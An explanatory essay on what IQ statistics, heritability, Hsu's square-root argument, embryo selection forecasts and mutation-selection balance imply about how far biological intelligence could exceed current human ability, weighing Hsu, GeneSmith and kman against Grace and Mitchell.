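# What human brain size, IQ differences and genius say about the limits of biological intelligence

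## Test scores, heritability and what "headroom" means

People differ widely in how well they reason, learn and solve problems, and psychologists have measured these differences with standardised tests for more than a century. Alfred Binet built the first widely used test to find schoolchildren with an intellectual disability. Researchers have since compared test scores with exam results, health and brain scans, and for about the past fifteen years with DNA.

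This work raises the question of how capable a biological brain could be, which no test measures directly. A few people, including the mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957), struck even their ablest colleagues as in a class of their own. Some writers take the gap between such people and everyone else as a sign that brains could become much more capable than any has been so far. Others think the differences among living people reveal very little about the limit. Both sides use terms from statistics and genetics whose technical meanings are narrower than their everyday ones, so this section defines them first.

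### How a test result becomes an IQ

IQ stands for intelligence quotient. Early testers calculated it by dividing a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. Modern scores instead express a person's result relative to a reference population, usually people of the same age in the same country, as Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025) explain in *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for constructing psychological tests.

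The scale's usual unit of spread is the standard deviation (SD). It is calculated by squaring each person's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For example, five people who are 160, 165, 170, 175 and 180 cm tall have an average height of 170 cm. The squared distances are 100, 25, 0, 25 and 100, which average 50, so the SD is the square root of 50, or about 7 cm. In a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average and about 95% within two.

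Test developers set the average IQ at 100 and the SD at 15 points. In the common method, they give the test to a large sample, rank the raw scores within each age group, and assign each rank the value it would have on a bell curve. Among 1,000 people of the same age, the person in the middle gets 100, someone who outscores 841 of them gets 115, someone who outscores 977 gets 130, and the second-best scorer gets about 145. *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples* applied this method to 24 million simulated test-takers, ranking them within 2,190 date-of-birth groups of about 11,000 each. Some tests skip the ranking and only rescale the raw scores, which preserves the shape of their distribution.

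IQ scores rank people, so a score of 130 shows how rare the result is but not how much more ability the person has than average. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Misuse of IQ Scores* that the 15 points from 65 to 80 need not cover the same amount of ability as the 15 points from 100 to 115, whereas 15 centimetres is the same length anywhere on a ruler. The problem gets worse at the very top, where there are few people to rank.

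### Correlation, and the general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures go together. At 1, knowing one measure gives you the other exactly, while at 0 it doesn't help you predict the other. Many of the correlations between brain measures and test scores are nearer to 0 than to 1. For example, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and intelligence in a sample of 18,426 middle-aged and older British adults.

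Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other "explains", in a statistical sense that does not imply causation. Variance is the SD squared, so for IQ it is 15 × 15 = 225. A measure that correlates 0.25 with IQ explains 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of that variance, which is about 6%, or 14 of the 225.

With a correlation of 0.25 between brain size and IQ, people whose brains are one SD larger than average have a mean IQ just under 104, a quarter of an SD above the population mean. Their IQs have an SD of about 14.5 points, compared with 15 for the whole population, so roughly four in ten of them score below 100. On a graph of brain size against IQ, people form a wide cloud with an upward tilt so slight that a viewer could easily miss it.

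Scores on different mental tests also correlate, always positively. People who do well on vocabulary tend to do well on number puzzles, memory for lists and patterns of abstract shapes. Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904. John Carroll later reanalyzed more than 400 sets of test data from the twentieth century and found in every one a general component that accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance, sometimes more. Psychologists call this component *g*, or general ability. The remaining differences come from narrower skills, such as memory or speed, and from chance on the day of the test.

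*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) describes *g* as a way of compressing data. Each person is a point with one coordinate for every test. If the tests were unrelated, the points would form a round cloud. Because the tests correlate, the cloud is stretched, and a person's *g* is their position along its longest axis. If there are ten tests and every pair correlates at one third, the longest axis accounts for (1 + 9 × ⅓) ÷ 10 = 40% of the variance, which is close to what Carroll found. If the ten tests were unrelated, no axis would account for more than 10%.

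None of this explains what *g* is, and Deary and colleagues say the cause of the pattern remains unknown. But two different sets of tests, given to the same people, yield nearly the same *g*, so it is not just a product of the tests a psychologist chose. An IQ from a test with varied questions is a reasonable estimate of a person's *g*.

### Variants and heritability

The human genome is about three billion letters of DNA long, and by Hsu's figures two people differ at roughly one letter in a thousand, or a few million in all. A variant, or allele, is one of the forms a stretch of DNA takes in different people. Everyone inherits two copies of each stretch, one from each parent, and the copies may differ.

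*Polygenic Trait*, a glossary entry from the US genome research institute NHGRI, defines a polygenic trait as one influenced by two or more genes. Test scores are an extreme case, with thousands of variants that each account for a tiny part of the differences in scores.

Variants are additive if their effects sum, whatever other variants a person carries. For example, if variants A and B are additive and each adds half a point of IQ, a person with both gains a full point. If B has an effect only in people who also carry A, the two are not additive, and B's effect on a person depends on the rest of their genome.

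Hsu combines the two ideas in a toy model. In it, 10,000 places in the genome affect ability, and at each one a rarer variant, with a frequency of one in ten, lowers ability very slightly. An average person carries about 1,000 of these variants, and the number varies by chance from person to person, with an SD of about 30. Someone who carries only 900 is therefore about three SDs above average in ability, which would be an IQ of about 145 if genes alone set the score. Someone who carries 1,100 is about three SDs below average.

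Genes alone don't set a test score, and heritability is the usual measure of how much they matter to the differences between people. It is the variance associated with genetic differences divided by the total variance. Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *How to estimate heritability*, distinguish narrow-sense heritability, which counts only additive genetic effects, from broad-sense heritability, which counts all genetic effects. Twin and family studies estimate the heritability of intelligence at about one half when all ages are pooled.

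Heritability applies to one population at one time. For example, if genetic differences account for 100 of a total variance of 200 in test scores, heritability is 50%. If schools and diets then become more equal, and the variance from everything else falls from 100 to 50, heritability rises to 100 ÷ 150, or 67%, even though nobody's DNA has changed.

Heritability also doesn't measure how "genetic" a trait is. *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence* gives the example of fingers. Genes build the five fingers of the human hand, but much of the variation in how many fingers people have comes from accidents with power tools and machines, so finger number has low heritability. Height is about 80% heritable, but that doesn't mean genes account for 136 cm of a 170 cm person's height. A trait's average can change even when its heritability is high. Hsu notes that mean height in European countries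 rose by almost two SDs as nutrition and hygiene improved.

### Three claims about headroom

Headroom is the gap between the ability people have now and the most a biological brain could have. Writers who say there is a lot of headroom may be making any of three claims.

The most modest claim is that the average person falls short of what the human design can produce. "Design" means the developmental plan that nearly all humans share and that each person's genome carries out more or less exactly, and it implies no designer. Some people do work that most people cannot, and they grew from the same plan as everybody else, so even one such person is enough to establish the claim. IQ scores can't establish it by themselves because they are based on rank, so some people would score 70 and others 130 even if everyone's abilities were nearly identical. The claim is safe, but it covers only levels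 of ability up to that of the ablest person on record.

A bolder claim is that a person who carried enough of the favourable variants already scattered across the world's population might surpass anyone who has ever lived. Hsu expects such a person to be "far beyond anything yet seen in human history". The existence of very able people doesn't settle the question, as the toy model shows. In one version of the model, each lowering variant a genome lacks adds the same small amount, all the way down to a person with none. In another, the gains stop once the number of lowering variants falls below 800. Both versions would produce the same bell curve and the same geniuses, because almost nobody has fewer than 800 by chance, so studying living people could not show which version was true.

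The third claim concerns a changed design, such as a brain larger than any human skull now holds, so the relevant differences are those between designs. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly one letter in a hundred by Hsu's figures, ten times the difference between two people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argues in an essay on the site Read the Sequences that Einstein and the village idiot have nearly the same brain, apart from some "engine tweaks", and that both are very far from the chimpanzee. Perhaps another change of design would open a similar gap above us. Einstein and other geniuses are no evidence either way, since they all had the ordinary human design. This claim could be true even if the one about combinations is false, since gains from existing variants might run out early and a larger brain might still do better.

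The rival reading is that the spread in tested ability is mostly noise around a fixed design. Grace (2015) suggests in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that the smartest people may be better instances of the design everyone has. On this reading, the average person does fall short of the design, but the spread reflects how often harmful mutations disrupt the way it is carried out. The spread would look much the same however hard it was to design a better brain.

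## The case that human differences show room above the average

The most explicit argument that people could be far more capable than anyone so far comes from Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University who also advised BGI, a Chinese genome-sequencing institute. His argument relies on combining existing genetic variants, so it doesn't require new genes or a bigger skull.

### The square-root argument

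Hsu assumes that about 10,000 variants influence ability and that their effects add together. If each variant has a favourable and an unfavourable form, equally common, and a coin toss decides which one a person gets, the average person has 5,000 favourable forms.

Most people have close to 5,000 favourable forms, because lucky and unlucky tosses mostly cancel. The SD of the number of heads in N tosses is half the square root of N, which is 50 for 10,000 tosses. So about two thirds of people have between 4,950 and 5,050. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above average, or 100 SDs.

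Hsu uses round numbers and leaves out the factor of one half in both the SD and the maximum. One SD is then the square root of N, or 100 extra favourable variants, and the most anyone could have is roughly 10,000 extra, so the maximum is still 100 SDs above average. He guesses that von Neumann might have been six SDs above average, which is about one person in a billion. That would give von Neumann about 600 more favourable variants than the average person, still thousands short of the maximum.

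Height shows the same cancelling in real data. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) report in *Heritable polygenic editing* that a typical common height variant changes a person's height by about a millimetre or less. The combined effect of about 12,000 such variants varies between people with an SD of only about 4 cm. If all 12,000 acted in the same direction, they could add up to as much as 12 metres.

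The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact value of N, the number of variants. If ability depended on only 36 variants, the maximum would be six SDs, and von Neumann would have had every one of them. With 2,500 variants the maximum is 50 SDs, and with 40,000 it is 200. Some of Hsu's simplifications inflate the figure. If the effect sizes follow a bell curve instead of all being equal, 100 SDs becomes about 80. If genes account for only half the variance in test scores, 100 genetic SDs are worth about 70 SDs of test score. How common each variant is also affects the maximum. But each of these corrections still leaves a maximum of tens of SDs.

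### What 100 SDs could mean

Hsu gave a popular version of the argument in the Nautilus article *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*. He converts 100 SDs into "more than 1,000 IQ points", but calls the figure crude and doubts that IQ scores have any meaning in that range. He is right, because an IQ score represents a rank among people. Hsu estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. The highest scorer among that many would have an IQ of about 200, so a score of 1,000 doesn't correspond to any rank.

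Hsu's estimate of 10,000 variants covers height as well as ability, so the same arithmetic puts the tallest possible person 100 SDs, or about seven metres, above the average. A human body could not stand up at that size. The arithmetic adds up effects measured in ordinary people, and for height some other limit must apply long before the total is reached. Hsu's claim could still be right, since seven or eight SDs would be enough to surpass everyone who has ever lived. The figure of 100 is best read as a sign that the supply of variants isn't what would limit us.

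Hsu also imagines that such a person would have nearly perfect recall of images and language, calculate very fast, visualise geometry in more than three dimensions, and follow several trains of thought at once. He expects all of this in one mind because different mental abilities correlate positively. That is weak evidence, because the correlations describe people within a few SDs of the average, and the square-root argument concerns only a position on a single scale.

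### Why chance never produces such a person

The chance of flipping 10,000 heads in a row is one in a number with more than 3,000 digits. Even a person 20 standard deviations above average would turn up only about once in 10^88 people, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived.

Ordinary reproduction doesn't build up favourable variants over the generations. If genetic effects add, a child's expected genetic standing is midway between the parents'. If a person whose genes put them six SDs above the mean has children with an average partner, the children will average three SDs above it. If those children also choose average partners, the grandchildren will average one and a half, and the next generation less than one.

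Choosing the best of many embryos raises expected IQ surprisingly little. In *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman (2025) calculate the gain from choosing the embryo whose DNA predicts the highest IQ. The best of two embryos would have an expected IQ about 2 points above the parents' average, the best of ten about 6 points, the best of 100 about 10.5, and the best of 200 only 11.5. Much larger gains would require either many generations of selection or a way to choose genetic variants directly.

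### Whether the effects add

Hsu's first evidence for additive effects comes from families. In the figures he cites, the IQs of identical twins who grew up apart correlate at 0.77, and those of full siblings who grew up apart at 0.38, almost exactly half as much. Siblings share about half of the DNA that varies between people, so this is the ratio we would expect if effects are additive. If ability depended heavily on particular combinations of variants, the sibling correlation should be well below half the twin correlation, because a child rarely inherits a whole combination. For example, if one parent carries a set of five variants on different chromosomes, a child has a 1 in 32 chance of inheriting them all. The samples are small, though, with 87 pairs of twins and 144 pairs of siblings.

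Hsu adds two theoretical reasons to expect mostly additive variation. First, sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of variants in every generation, so natural selection works fastest on variants that help whoever inherits them, regardless of their other genes. Second, if the less common form of each variant is rare, few people carry two that interact. When one person in ten carries each, only one in a hundred carries both, so their interaction contributes little to the differences between people. Hsu summarizes this as "Biology = linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets". Visscher and colleagues agree that most genetic variation is additive, citing large human studies and selection experiments in model organisms.

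As Hsu notes, the point about rarity implies that differences between living people would look additive even if many variants interacted strongly. The additive pattern, like the bell curve in the toy model, is therefore weak evidence for his conclusion about a genome unlike any living person's. His argument depends mainly on whether the effects keep adding up in such a genome, and anyone who accepts that they do has little reason to dispute the rest.

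### Where the 10,000 comes from

Hsu's own estimate of the number of variants rested on poor data. He used several thousand people with both DNA readings and measurements of height or cognitive ability, compared them in pairs, and counted the places in the genome where each pair differed. If thousands of variants matter, two people further apart in ability should differ at more places. The count rose by roughly 40 for each SD of difference.

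In Hsu's model, that number should equal the square root of pN, where p is the frequency of the less common form. A value of 40 makes pN 1,600. Hsu took p to be between 0.1 and 0.2, which puts N between 8,000 and 16,000, or roughly 10,000.

Two people in the sample differed at about 261,000 of the places tested, give or take 1,500, and Hsu was looking for a change of 40. A million independent pairs would have averaged out the noise. With a few thousand people he could reduce it only to between 50 and 100 places, which he admits is "somewhat larger than the signal", so the measurement was consistent with no signal at all. Hsu argued that it still gave an upper limit not much above 10,000 variants, since a much larger number would have produced a detectable signal. That limit seems too low. By his own formula, a signal of 100 places would mean 50,000 to 100,000 variants, and noise of that size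 could have hidden it.

Hsu based his lower limit for the number of variants on the absence of large genetic effects in other studies. If a few genes controlled ability, each should shift IQ by something like 15 points, but the largest effect anyone had detected was under one point. He concluded that there must be at least thousands of variants.

Later studies with far more data have produced estimates close to his. Most use a program called MiXeR, which analyzes the results of a genome-wide association study, a survey that tests millions of variants one by one for a link with a trait. The program, described in *Mapping the Genetic Landscape of Psychiatric Disorders With the MiXeR Toolset* (van der Meer, Hindley and colleagues, 2025), assumes that some variants have no effect on the trait and that the effects of the others follow a bell curve, and it finds the mixture that best fits the results.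 It then estimates how many of the strongest variants are needed to account for 90% of the heritability that common variants carry.

Height provided a good test of MiXeR's estimates. Using data from about a million people, MiXeR estimated that 9,400 variants influence height. A later study of 5.4 million people found 9,683, which accounted for all of the heritability due to common variants.

*Unraveling the shared genetics of common epilepsies and general cognitive ability* used MiXeR to estimate that about 11,000 variants (SD 300) influence cognitive ability. *Bidirectional genetic overlap between autism spectrum disorder and cognitive traits* used the same method and estimated about 11,700. The square root of 11,000 is about 105, so Hsu's arithmetic holds. These estimates can't support his other premise, that genetic effects are additive, because MiXeR assumes it.

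Many more places in the genome could affect ability if they changed. Zhu, Simons and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints*, estimate that mutations at about 1.32% of the genome, or some 40 million letters of DNA, would affect a typical brain-related trait, compared with 0.27% for other traits. Nearly everyone has the same letter at most of these places today, so they add nothing to Hsu's total, which counts only variants already in circulation.

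### Some people seem better endowed all round

GeneSmith and kman give a less mathematical reason to expect room for improvement. They write that some people have the potential to be brilliant, some live well into their nineties despite smoking and eating junk food, and some sleep four hours a night for decades with no ill effects. These people's children are much more likely than unrelated people to share the advantage. GeneSmith and kman call this "genetic privilege" and conclude that many people would be better off with genes closer to those of the most privileged.

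The modest claim that there is room above the human average is hard to dispute. The essay uses it mainly to answer the suspicion that every genetic advantage must have a hidden drawback. The answer is only partly convincing, since brilliance or needing very little sleep may have drawbacks that nobody has noticed.

The studies that counted the variants also looked at how variants that affect intelligence affect other traits. Nearly all of the roughly 2,900 variants that influence epilepsy also influence cognitive ability, and at 63% of them, the form that raises the risk of epilepsy goes with lower test performance. Autism shows the opposite pattern. It shares about 11,100 variants with intelligence, and at 58% of those, the form that goes with a higher score also goes with a higher likelihood of autism. Having every variant that raises test scores would therefore affect many other traits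 too.

### Selection can go far beyond the spread it starts with

GeneSmith and kman base their bold claim about combining genetic variants on chicken breeding. Breeders have raised the weight of chickens by about 40 standard deviations over their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, which the essay compares to a person 14 feet tall. Most of the change came from combining existing variants in one bird, not from new mutations. The variation in weight within a wild flock was therefore a very poor guide to how heavy a chicken could get.

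Evolution has done something similar to brains. Human brain volume has an SD of about 10%, and our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Tripling a quantity takes roughly 12 successive increases of 10%, so the gap between the species is about 12 times the SD within ours. Going from a mouse's roughly 75 million neurons to a human's roughly 85 billion takes about 74 increases of 10%.

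These comparisons are relevant to the claim about a changed design, because our ancestors had millions of years for new mutations to arise and spread. They show that a species can vary little in intelligence and still differ hugely from some other possible species. They can't show that a species more intelligent than ours is also possible, since a species already at a limit would have much the same history.

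### Evolution was working towards something else

Evolution may not have produced greater ability, even if it was possible, because natural selection favors a talent for proofs or inventions only so far as it leads to more surviving children. A bigger or busier brain needs more food, and a larger head makes birth more dangerous. A gain in reasoning that didn't make up for these drawbacks for a forager might well do so for someone with plenty of food and a hospital nearby.

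The essay's example of such a mismatch is a variant of the gene ERAP2. It went from 40% to 70% of the population of Denmark in about a century because it helped people survive the bubonic plague, but today it raises the risk of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. GeneSmith and kman call variants like this "wartime variants". They advise against removing all of them in case a plague returns, so the example also shows that evolution may have had good reasons for favoring them.

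This reply is in some tension with Hsu's argument. Hsu assumes that selection favoured intelligence for a very long time, so he expects the unfavourable forms to be the rare ones. Both can be true if selection raised ability until the drawbacks of raising it further matched the benefits. In that case, the remaining room depends on which drawbacks still matter. Cheap food has removed one of them, but a person with an extreme number of favourable variants might run into others that no living person has faced.

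### What GeneSmith and kman forecast

GeneSmith and kman forecast that, with the data available in 2025, changing 500 well-chosen variants in one embryo would give it an IQ about 50 points above its parents'. With a million genomes matched to IQ scores, they forecast that 300 changes would be enough for a stronger predisposition to genius than anyone has ever had, though they note that a predisposition doesn't guarantee genius. They expect the gain to be nearly the same whatever the starting point, because even a very clever person carries thousands of variants that lower IQ.

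The forecast of 50 points comes to 0.1 points per change, less than the 0.15 implied by Hsu's rate of 100 variants for 15 points. The other forecast requires a much larger effect per change. Its 300 changes would have to add 90 points, or 0.3 points each, to take an average embryo past von Neumann's supposed six SDs. That is possible if better data reveal which variants have the largest effects, but nobody has those data yet.

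GeneSmith and kman ranked variants by the size of their effects and added the effects together, so their forecasts depend on Hsu's assumption that the effects add. They corrected for uncertainty about which of several neighbouring variants is the real cause, and for the unreliability of the test behind much of the data. This British test gives people two minutes to answer 13 questions, and the same person's scores on two occasions correlate at only 0.61, compared with about 0.9 for good IQ tests.

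The same method gave badly wrong results elsewhere in the essay. In March 2025 GeneSmith and kman cut their forecast for life expectancy to a third of its earlier value because they had misread how the underlying study reported its effects. They also lowered their forecasts for disease. GeneSmith was about to raise money for a company working on such changes, which is another reason to treat the more optimistic numbers with some care.

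A reader commenting on *How to Make Superbabies* raises a more basic objection. If many variants raise or lower some quantity in the brain that has a best value, one change moves the quantity towards that value, but hundreds of changes in the same direction move it past.

Visscher and colleagues applied the additive method more cautiously, to medical traits. They predicted that changing five variants would lower a person's LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by about five SDs. That unusually large figure depends on a few rare protective variants with big effects. Ten changes would shift blood pressure by only about one SD. They warn that a large shift in a trait could do harm if natural selection has been keeping that trait near a middle value. GeneSmith and kman say that the first generation probably shouldn't go much beyond the natural human range.

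## The case that human differences are noise around one design

Hsu, GeneSmith and kman treat the differences between people as improvements that nobody has yet combined in one genome. The rival view is that the differences are mostly damage to a design nearly everyone shares, and that a genius is someone with unusually little of that damage.

### The rocket cars

Katja Grace, writing about the pace of AI progress for the research project AI Impacts, asks readers to imagine owning a yard full of rocket cars. The cars look the same, but some can go a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is also building a car from scratch, which is still slower than every car in the yard. Because the cars in the yard are so alike, the owner expects the home-made car to be going very fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

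The owner is wrong because the slow cars are rocket cars with something broken. One with a broken fuel tank has nearly all the engineering of a fast car, so a mechanic might fix it in an afternoon. The home-made car has almost none of that engineering, and Grace suggests that the same gain in speed could take two centuries. Likewise, the smartest people may have the same brain design as everyone else, with fewer defects.

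Grace adds the extreme case of a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. Nobody thought machines were about to overtake living people just because they had already matched dead ones. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity. Grace replied that intelligent and unintelligent brains also differ in important ways that their structure doesn't reveal, so a close resemblance between two brains is no sign that one could easily become the other.

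Grace was answering an argument about AI. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky contrasts two drawings of the scale of intelligence. The usual one is a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. In the one he prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this drawing in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". People who accept Yudkowsky's drawing sometimes infer that AI would cross the short distance from village idiot to Einstein very quickly, and be superhuman before anyone noticed that it was nearly human.

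Grace rejects that inference but does not dispute that the scale of intelligence extends far beyond Einstein. In the comments under the article, Grace agrees that AI far beyond human abilities is likely, but doubts that the similarity of human brains is a reason to think so. AI Impacts' page *The range of human intelligence* explicitly leaves open how far intelligence can exceed the human level.

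AI Impacts also doubts that the idiot and Einstein are close in ability. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Chess programs took roughly forty years to improve from a rating of 1300, a modest amateur's level, to 2800, a world champion's. AI Impacts concedes that practice and narrow skills may explain much of the range between people, and that most of its examples of slow progress are board games. Those examples also predate today's general-purpose AI systems, so they are better evidence about chess than about how quickly AI in general crosses the human range.

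### How mutation and selection keep people different

The rocket car analogy doesn't explain why so many members of a species would be like the broken cars. Grace's explanation is mutation-selection balance, the steady state in which new harmful mutations arise as fast as natural selection removes old ones.

Every child has about 70 single-letter DNA mutations that neither parent had. Zhu and colleagues estimated that 1.32% of the genome affects a typical brain-related trait, so roughly one of the 70 falls in that part. To keep the sums simple, suppose that each child gets one such mutation, that it lowers IQ by half a point, and that its carriers have 0.1% fewer children on average.

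If a population started with no harmful variants and mutation added one per person each generation, the first generation of children would have one each, the next about two, and so on. Selection slows this build-up by removing about 0.1% of the copies each generation. When people carry 100 variants each, selection removes only 0.1 per person, while mutation adds one. At 500, selection removes 0.5. At 1,000, it removes as many as mutation adds, and the build-up stops.

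People don't all carry exactly 1,000 variants, because each child gets a random half of each parent's DNA. As in Hsu's toy model, the number varies with an SD of about 32, the square root of 1,000. At half an IQ point per variant, that gives an SD of 16 points, about as much as people actually differ, even though no one in this imaginary population has a better design than anyone else.

According to AI Impacts, the balance depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection for intelligence, and the harm that an average mutation does. If selection in the example were four times stronger, people would carry 250 variants and the SD would fall to 8 points. If mutations were twice as common, people would carry 2,000 and the SD would rise to about 22. The calculation doesn't include how hard it is to improve the brain. Two species with the same values for these three quantities would therefore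 have the same spread, even if one were a few mutations short of a much better brain and the other had the best brain that biology allows.

The geneticist Gerald Crabtree argued that harmful mutations have been piling up and that an Athenian from 1000 BC would be among the brightest people alive today. In Popular Science's *Are People Getting Dumber?*, the geneticist Kevin Mitchell agrees that new mutations arise in every generation but replies that Crabtree "ignores the other side of the equation, which is selection". The example population loses nothing when selection is included, but without it would lose half a point per generation, or about 50 points since 1000 BC.

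In the example, the balance would take about a thousand generations, or more than 25,000 years, to adjust to a change in the strength of selection. Farming is only about 12,000 years old, so people today may not have reached the balance that suits their present way of life. This affects how large a spread we should expect, but it doesn't make the spread more informative about better designs.

The less likely a wide spread in human intelligence would be if brains were hard to improve, the more strongly it suggests that they are easy to improve. Suppose someone thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and is sure that people would differ widely if brains were easy to improve. If harmful mutations had a 90% chance of producing a wide spread even if brains were hard to improve, then seeing one should raise this person's confidence in "easy" only from 50% to about 53%. If the chance were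 50%, it should rise to 67%. Grace says only that the chance "shouldn't be very low" until we learn more about where human variation comes from. That allows some inference from the spread, but not the confident one that Grace was criticizing.

Grace allows that the spread would be more informative about design if the harm done by a single mutation were closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly better brain. There is no obvious reason to expect that relationship, since the damage from cutting a wire in a circuit depends on what the wire does, not on how long an engineer would need to improve the circuit.

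### Why everyone has the same parts

Any two people differ at millions of places in their DNA, so the argument also needs a reason to think that people share one design. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, found that reason in sexual reproduction. A complex adaptation, such as an eye or whatever machinery people use to learn a language, needs many genes that work together. Sex keeps breaking up combinations of genes, so if the necessary genes varied much from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit a complete set.

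*The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, another essay by Yudkowsky, illustrates this with numbers. If an adaptation needs six genes and one person in ten has each of them, only one person in a million has all six. Natural selection can't favour the set, because it almost never occurs. Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve one gene at a time. A gene that depends on another gives little advantage until the other is common, so by the time an adaptation involves dozens of genes, practically everyone has all of them. Yudkowsky compares this to the way one bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another though both have wings.

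Tooby and Cosmides conclude that inherited differences between people are mostly differences of quantity in parts everyone has. They were writing about personality, and they attribute most of its inherited variation either to mutations or to a side effect of defence against parasites. A parasite adapted to one person's body chemistry does less well in someone with different chemistry, so selection can preserve variety in the body's proteins. Some of those proteins also work in the brain, where the variety may alter behaviour without serving any purpose.

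This reasoning also explains why adaptations have low heritability, a point the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Personality* makes in its summary of the paper. Everybody has the genes for them, just as everybody has the genes for five fingers on each hand. Test scores have a heritability of about one half, which suggests that the genetic differences behind them mostly affect how well the machinery works rather than which machinery people have.

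The rule has exceptions. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that selection can preserve two forms of a gene indefinitely if each is an advantage when rare, and that a gene that does no harm on its own can spread when only a fifth of the population carries its partner. Another reader suggested that there may be so many minor adaptations that most people lack several. Those gaps would also be a kind of fault, but a person with all the adaptations might be noticeably more able than anyone alive.

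Yudkowsky concludes from the shared design that Einstein and the village idiot are close in intelligence. Grace argues from the same premise that their brains could be nearly identical in design and still perform very differently, as a working rocket car and a broken one do. Her conclusion is safer because it doesn't assume that a small difference in DNA makes only a small difference to what a brain can do.

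### Mitchell's view of the remaining variation

Mitchell applied the idea of damage to intelligence in *The Genetics of Stupidity* (Mitchell, 2012). He distinguishes the mutations that made our ancestors cleverer from those that make living people differ in intelligence. Selection would have spread the first kind through the whole species long ago, so they no longer vary. The second kind are probably mostly harmful, because there are "many more ways of screwing something up than of improving it". Mitchell suggests looking for mutations that lower people's intelligence below that of an ideal, undamaged human, rather than for genes for intelligence. These mutations might be entirely different in different people.

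When Mitchell wrote this, searches for common variants that affect intelligence had found none, and he counted that in favour of his view. Later searches with far more people found a great many, so that part of his case no longer holds. His book *Innate* (2018) takes a broader position. According to Dorothy Bishop's *Review of 'Innate' by Kevin Mitchell* (2019), he now thinks that common variants can set a person's general level of risk for a disorder, and that rarer mutations with large effects then determine how far that risk is realised.

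He still expects new mutations to lower intelligence. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Observations on the heritability of intelligence* (2018), he contrasts intelligence with traits that have a best value somewhere in the middle. A mutation that disrupts the development of such a trait may make it too high or too low. He argues that the development of intelligence is geared toward the highest level possible, so a disruption nearly always lowers it. Intelligence also involves so many genes that new mutations have a very large target.

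Some variants may persist for reasons other than slow selection. A variant that improves reasoning but makes birth more dangerous could persist because the benefit and harm cancel out. Others may help only when combined with certain other variants. Suppose that brain cells do best if they stop dividing at a particular moment, and that one variant makes them stop slightly later. It would help people whose cells tend to stop too early and harm those whose cells already stop too late. Its average effect across the population might be close to zero, and adding it to every genome would be a mistake.

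Bishop's review gives a real example of one mutation with very different outcomes. Some children lack a stretch of chromosome 16, and others have an extra copy of it. Both groups have raised rates of autism, intellectual disability and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but 52% of the children with the deletion and 37% of those with the duplication had no psychiatric diagnosis. The rest of their DNA or their environment may explain the difference. The data cover diagnoses rather than test scores, so they support Mitchell's general picture of development more than any claim about IQ.

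Mitchell adds chance as a third possible explanation. Cells copy their genes into working instructions in irregular bursts, so two cells with the same DNA can behave differently. The products of one gene switch others on, which can turn a small early difference into a large one. Even identical twins therefore grow somewhat different brains. Mitchell also thinks that some mutations do no specific damage but make development less able to compensate for such accidents, which widens the range of outcomes. Part of the spread in ability would then be random noise that involves no difference in design.

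### Are people near a ceiling?

Grace argues that the spread in tested ability is poor evidence about how much room for improvement remains, and the premises support this conclusion well. Grace does not argue for the stronger conclusion that people, or at least the ablest of them, are already close to the most that the human design can do.

They don't support the strong one. In the worked example, the average person has 1,000 faults that each lower IQ by half a point. If the effects simply add, someone with no faults would score 500 points above the average, or about 32 SDs. This is Hsu's square-root argument again (the square root of 1,000 is about 32), so describing the variants as damage doesn't lower the ceiling. Someone six SDs above average, as Hsu guesses von Neumann was, would still have about 810 faults.

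The strong conclusion would follow if the faults were few and large. If people had three on average, about one in twenty would have none and would be at the ceiling, less than two SDs above average. But the studies described earlier estimate that around 11,000 common variants affect ability. Some of these may be harmless alternatives rather than faults, but with so many variants involved, it seems unlikely that a handful of serious defects accounts for most of the spread.

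It would also follow if the gains from removing faults ran out early. Fixing a leak can only bring a car back up to its design speed, so perhaps the ablest people are already at theirs and their remaining faults hardly matter. That is possible, but it requires an extra assumption about how faults combine, which mutation-selection balance doesn't imply. If everyone has some faults, a person with none might still be abler than anyone alive.

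Mitchell's claim that selection has pushed intelligence as high as possible looks like a better argument for a ceiling, but the limits he describes are weak evidence of what a brain could do. In a passage from his book reprinted in Jeung's *Humankind's "Cognitive Niche" Gave Us Culture, Says Author of 'Innate'*, Mitchell says he thinks each gain in intelligence made the next more valuable. The rise may have stopped when babies' heads became too big for the birth canal, or when the brain, which uses about 20% of our energy, needed too much food. Hospitals and cheap food have since eased both limits.

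The fact that humans share one design may even be a reason to expect that a better one is possible. Yudkowsky points out that once many genes depend on an older gene, a change that would improve the older gene by itself is likely to break the others, so the older gene stays as it is. A design that grew this way probably still contains early features that no engineer starting afresh would choose, though the improvements may not be easy to find.

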